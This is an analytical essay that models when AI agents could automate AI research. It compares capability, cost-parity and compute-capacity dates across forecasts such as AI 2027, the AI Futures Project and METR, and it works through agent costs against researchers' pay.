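A person who uses an agent throughout the work could do better than either alone. For example, one contributor spent 16 hours on a NanoGPT record that adapted a published idea, and almost all of that time went into tuning. Agents already do a lot of tuning, so handing it over could free the contributor to look for new ideas. If people always chose well when to use the agent, the combined curve would lie above both separate curves.

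People don't always make good choices about using AI. METR cites its own 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues as evidence that people with AI assistance can perform worse than people without it. Supervising agents also takes time. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates teams in which agents write and test code, while developers supervise them, answer design questions and step in when they fail. It also counts the cost of bugs that reach users. In most of its scenarios, the team spends more on developers than on agents, and more capable agents lower the total cost partly because they need less supervision. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how often agents need help.

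A low expenditure horizon doesn't rule out a large effect on research. An agent that stops making progress after spending $3,300 on its own might still save a researcher hours every week. METR drew its curve for researchers and AI combined from invented data, because measuring a real one would require comparing researchers working with and without AI, and such an experiment is difficult to organise.

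## What budgets do to forecast dates for automated AI research

A forecast of automated AI research could refer to any of three dates. The capability date is when an agent can first do the work, whatever the cost. The parity date is when it can do the work for no more than a person's pay. The capacity date is when a company has enough chips to run as many agents as it needs.

Suppose an agent first completes month-long research projects in January 2028, at three times a researcher's pay. If prices fall fivefold a year, the agent will cost the same as a researcher by September. But a company with 1,000 researchers might then have enough chips for only 100 such agents, so people would still do most of the research.

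The dates don't have to come in this order. An agent that is cheap from the start reaches parity as soon as it is capable, and a company willing to overpay can automate work before the parity date.

### Where cost enters the forecasts

Cost plays its largest role in *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress. In it, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate when the leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". To meet their definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

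Lifland and Jurkovic also include cost as an explicit parameter. They count a task towards an agent's time horizon only if the agent does it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person, then add time for agents to improve from human cost and speed to the superhuman level. In the model that extends METR's trend, the median addition is 4 months, because they judged that agents were already 5 to 10 times cheaper than people on average. Their second model adds up the gaps left after agents master a set of research-engineering tasks. Its median additions are 6.9 months for Lifland, 6 for Jurkovic and 13.5 for a group of professional forecasters. The ranges are wide, with Lifland's 80% interval running from 1 to 48 months.

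These additions look too short. Lifland later found a mistake in how he combined cost and speed, and said correcting it would have given 0.7 to 1.9 years instead of 6.9 months. He also relied on token prices that fell much faster than the five- to tenfold a year that seems reasonable for agent tasks. If 5% of the computing budget equals the engineers' pay, the agents must do 900 times the engineers' work for the same money. Falling from human cost to 1/900 of it would take about three years if prices fell tenfold a year, or a little over four if they fell fivefold.

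Jurkovic guessed that the first systems with the necessary skills would need to become 10 to 100 times cheaper before they cost less per hour of work than an engineer. He also thought developers might always keep costs low, in which case these systems could be cheap from the start.

In December 2025, the forecasters behind AI 2027 switched to a less demanding milestone. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an "automated coder" as an AI that can replace all of a company's human coders while using 5% of the company's computing supply. It has to be as productive as those coders would be without AI, but it doesn't have to outnumber them or work 30 times as fast. The definition now accounts for cost, so the forecast doesn't add a separate delay for it. An agent that needed half of the company's chips to do the same work wouldn't count, so the forecast date can be later than the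 date when AI can first do the work.

The 5% limit is a share of the computing budget, so it doesn't always match cost parity with human coders. If a company pays its coders $500 million a year and spends $10 billion on computing, 5% of the computing budget equals their pay. If the computing budget doubles and the coders' pay stays the same, the agents can cost twice as much as the coders and still meet the limit. The milestone therefore becomes easier to reach as computing budgets grow faster than coders' pay.

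This definition also doesn't match the data behind the forecast. The model estimates how capable an automated coder must be by extending METR's trend, and METR doesn't tie its token limits to human pay. If horizons have grown partly because agents spend more per hour of human work, as Ord suspects, the extended trend gives too early a date for agents limited to a fixed share of the chips.

According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a company has reached the milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

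A company making that choice would consider cost, but the AI wouldn't have to be cheaper. Suppose AI produces $1 billion of coding work a year for $600 million, while the engineers produce $400 million of work for $200 million. The company would keep the AI because it gains $400 million from the AI and $200 million from the engineers, even though each dollar's worth of work costs 60 cents from the AI and 50 cents from the engineers. This assumes the company can't hire more engineers who are just as productive.

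In its delayed second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to date the automated coder, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift. Uplift is how many times faster engineers work because of AI. The simplest version uses Kokotajlo's estimates of three numbers:

- uplift today is 2;
- uplift minus 1 doubles every five months;
- an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

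Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This calculation doesn't include prices or wages. Prices still affect today's uplift, because engineers can use only as much AI as their company will pay for, but extending the trend assumes the company can keep paying for whatever the trend requires.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out the cost of agents. It assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't do, and that their work always limits the pace of progress because they are slower. The amount of AI labor therefore doesn't affect the result, although computing power still matters as an input to research.

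| Forecast | Milestone | How cost enters |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Jurkovic | Superhuman coder | In the definition and as a stated parameter |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Automated coder | In the definition, as 5% of computing supply |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 updates | Automated coder | Implied by the company's choice, with no price or wage in the simple uplift model |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research and development automated | Absent |

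Economists have defined a milestone that corresponds more directly to the parity date. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers "at an equal cost". They don't forecast when this will happen, and they note that companies might keep employing people afterwards.

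### From a 16-hour horizon to a working month

The delay formula from the section on falling prices shows how far apart the capability and parity dates could be. Suppose the best agent has a horizon of 16 hours. Reaching 167 hours, or one working month, would take about 3.4 doublings. If horizons double every four months, the capability date is 13.5 months away.

Now suppose that at 16 hours the agent costs as much as a person, and that the cost ratio for tasks agents have just become able to do doubles each year. By the time an agent can do a month-long task, it costs 2.2 times as much as the person. At the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues assumed, the agent costs about $52,000 and the person $24,000. If prices fall fivefold a year, it takes another 5.8 months for the agent's cost to fall to the person's pay, so cost parity on month-long tasks is 19.4 months away. The cost-parity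 horizon doubles every 5.7 months instead of every four.

The table shows how this changes with other assumptions. Both dates are in months from the time when the horizon is 16 hours.

| Cost ratio at 16 hours | Yearly change in starting ratio | Yearly fall in prices | Capability date | Parity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Any | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 1 | Doubles | 10-fold | 13.5 | 17.6 |
| 1 | Doubles | 5-fold | 13.5 | 19.4 |
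| 1 | Doubles | 2-fold | 13.5 | 27.1 |
| 3 | Doubles | 5-fold | 13.5 | 27.6 |
| 0.1 | Doubles | 5-fold | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The two dates coincide if the cost ratio stays at 1. They also coincide if agents start at a tenth of human pay and the ratio doubles every year. The ratio would take 3.3 years to reach 1, and by then horizons would have grown to about 16,000 hours, or eight working years. The starting ratio therefore matters as much as its growth rate.

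All of these inputs are assumptions. The four-month doubling time is close to recent estimates. The website *Recursive R&D Atlas* reports that horizons grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours between March 2024 and March 2026, which works out to a doubling every 3.2 months. The fivefold fall in prices comes from tasks much shorter than a month.

Nobody has measured how the cost ratio at the horizon changes from year to year. With horizons growing eightfold a year, costs would grow sixteenfold a year if the ratio doubled annually, so cost would be proportional to task length to the power of 4/3. That exponent is higher than AISI's fitted range of 0.7 to 1.0 for token use, but lower than the 1.7 implied by AISI's illustration.

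The illustration also starts at 16 hours, above which METR called measurements with its earlier tasks unreliable. If the best model's horizon is now about a working week, a month is only two doublings away, but there is little experience with tasks of that length. Larger budgets could also bring the capability date forward, since AISI found a steeper trend with a higher token limit, but the parity date might not move as much.

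If the ratios in the table cover single attempts, a 50% success rate doubles the average cost of each success, because failed attempts must be paid for too. Assuming prices fall fivefold a year, this adds 5.2 months to the forecast wherever the agent's cost would otherwise have only just matched human pay.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives an estimate that is much more favourable to agents. It tentatively puts their 50% horizon in March 2026 at between a month and several years on software tasks whose results are easy to check, assuming a budget for tokens and experiments roughly equal to what a person would cost. If the estimate is right, the parity date for month-long tasks of this kind had already passed. But it relies on a few demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own, and Redwood Research expects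 the horizon at 90% reliability to be much shorter.

### Why an AI company might not wait for parity

An AI company may have good reasons to spend more on an agent than on a person, such as speed. Suppose a researcher would take five days and $20,000 to do a piece of work that an agent could do in one day for $40,000. If 1,000 GPUs that rent for $2 an hour would sit idle for the extra four days, waiting for the researcher costs another $192,000. The agent is then a much better choice, even though its cost ratio is 2.

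Another reason is that a company can't hire unlimited numbers of top researchers at their current pay, so an additional one can be worth much more than the salary. In METR's NanoGPT study, assuming a higher cost for human work greatly lengthened the best agent's expenditure horizon.

AI companies can also use their own models before anyone else. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that a company's internal models would be about 1.2 months ahead of public ones, with a range of about a week to six months. A company with spare chips also pays only the cost of running the model, without the profit margin that customers pay.

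Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that both companies consider research agents worth a lot of computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In an Anthropic survey, engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also says that the code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

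All of these figures are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues, who collected them, think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. None of the figures compares what the agents cost with what people would have charged for the same work. A company that greatly increases its spending on agents presumably believes they are worth the money, but it could believe this whether they cost a tenth of a researcher's pay or three times that pay.

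An outside analysis by Epoch AI points the same way, with more modest numbers. It covered 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

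### How computing capacity limits the number of agents

Once its chips are fully in use, an AI company can no longer treat its own tokens as cheap. If a batch of tokens costs $3 to generate and a customer would pay $10 for it, using the batch for research costs the company the $10 it could have earned. If the chips would otherwise have run experiments, the company gives up the results of those experiments instead.

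How much this matters depends on the number of agents. The table shows the yearly cost of matching the output of an AI company's 1,000 engineers, each working 2,000 hours a year, and of producing 900 times as much, roughly what a superhuman coder would have to do. The lower rate is close to the cost of AISI's long hacking runs, and the higher rate is Ord's figure for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks.

| Agent's cost per human hour | Matching the engineers | 900 times their output |
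|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 million | $7.2 billion |
| $120 | $240 million | $216 billion |

At $4 an hour, a large AI company could replace the engineers' output at almost no cost, and capacity would be a constraint only if it wanted hundreds of times as much. At $120 an hour, the company could not come close to producing 900 times as much. If its capacity for the same work grew about 14-fold a year, the rate calculated earlier for providers, it would take about 2.6 years to go from matching the engineers to producing 900 times their output.

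Adding many more agents also brings diminishing returns. In the AI Futures Project's model, multiplying the number of coders by 100 helps about as much as making the existing coders ten times as fast. More code leads to more experiments, which need chips too. When the forecasters included computing power for experiments in their model, their median date for the superhuman coder became about a year later. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. A company that gave most of those chips to coding agents would leave the agents little computing power to test their ideas.

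The AI Futures Project handles capacity more explicitly when it forecasts AI that can do other kinds of work. To reach its milestone for matching top experts, a system must be able to do 95% of remote jobs in the United States, but it only has to be able to do any tenth of them at once, using half of the country's AI computing power. This definition deliberately allows for a period when AI can do nearly every remote job but there aren't enough chips to run it in all of them.

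Limited capacity also affects whether automated research would speed itself up. Cunningham and colleagues ask when better AI would make progress keep accelerating without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They roughly estimate that each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's reported fourfold gain, if accurate, would mean an increase of about 9% per point since early 2025, which is too little. They expect the increase per point to be rising.

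They also give a formula for the increase per point, γ · S, where S is the share of research spending that goes to running agents and γ measures how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Existing estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3. Even at 0.3, agents would have to take up about half of all research spending to reach the 15% threshold, and at 0.15 they would need all of it. This calculation from their numbers is uncertain because the estimates of γ are based on research from 2023 and no AI company has published S. But it suggests that better models may speed up research only modestly as long as companies spend most of their research money on staff and experiments.

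Forecasts based on coding uplift may therefore overestimate how long the recent trend can last. If OpenAI's figure is correct, coding agents used at most 1% of its research computing before the 100-fold increase, since the share can't exceed 100%. A second increase of that size is possible only if the share is still 1% or less. Anthropic's uplift may also have grown partly because agents used a larger share of its computing. If so, it will grow more slowly once agents use as much of the computing budget as the company can spare, unless the models become more efficient.

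In a note on the same work, METR (2026) says that a shortage of data, training power, agent capacity or experiments could make an acceleration fade. It doesn't find the evidence for any of these shortages overwhelming, and it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Why parity matters more for ordinary firms

Most firms have much less reason to pay extra for an agent. An insurer that needs ordinary business software can usually hire developers at the going wage, and getting the software a month sooner is rarely worth twice the price. The insurer also pays the list price for tokens and must pay someone to check the results. In the GDPval study, review and rework used up most of GPT-5's cost advantage.

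AI's measured effects outside the AI industry are still small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The survey doesn't show how much of the reason for these small effects is cost, since firms also need time to reorganise work around a new technology.

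The same agent could therefore automate work at an AI company well before it does so elsewhere. If an agent costs twice as much as a person, an AI company in a hurry might use it at once. If prices fell fivefold a year, a firm that needs the agent to cost no more than a person would wait about five months, and a firm that needs it to cost half as much, to leave room for the cost of review, would wait about ten. If prices only halved each year, the two firms would wait one year and two years.
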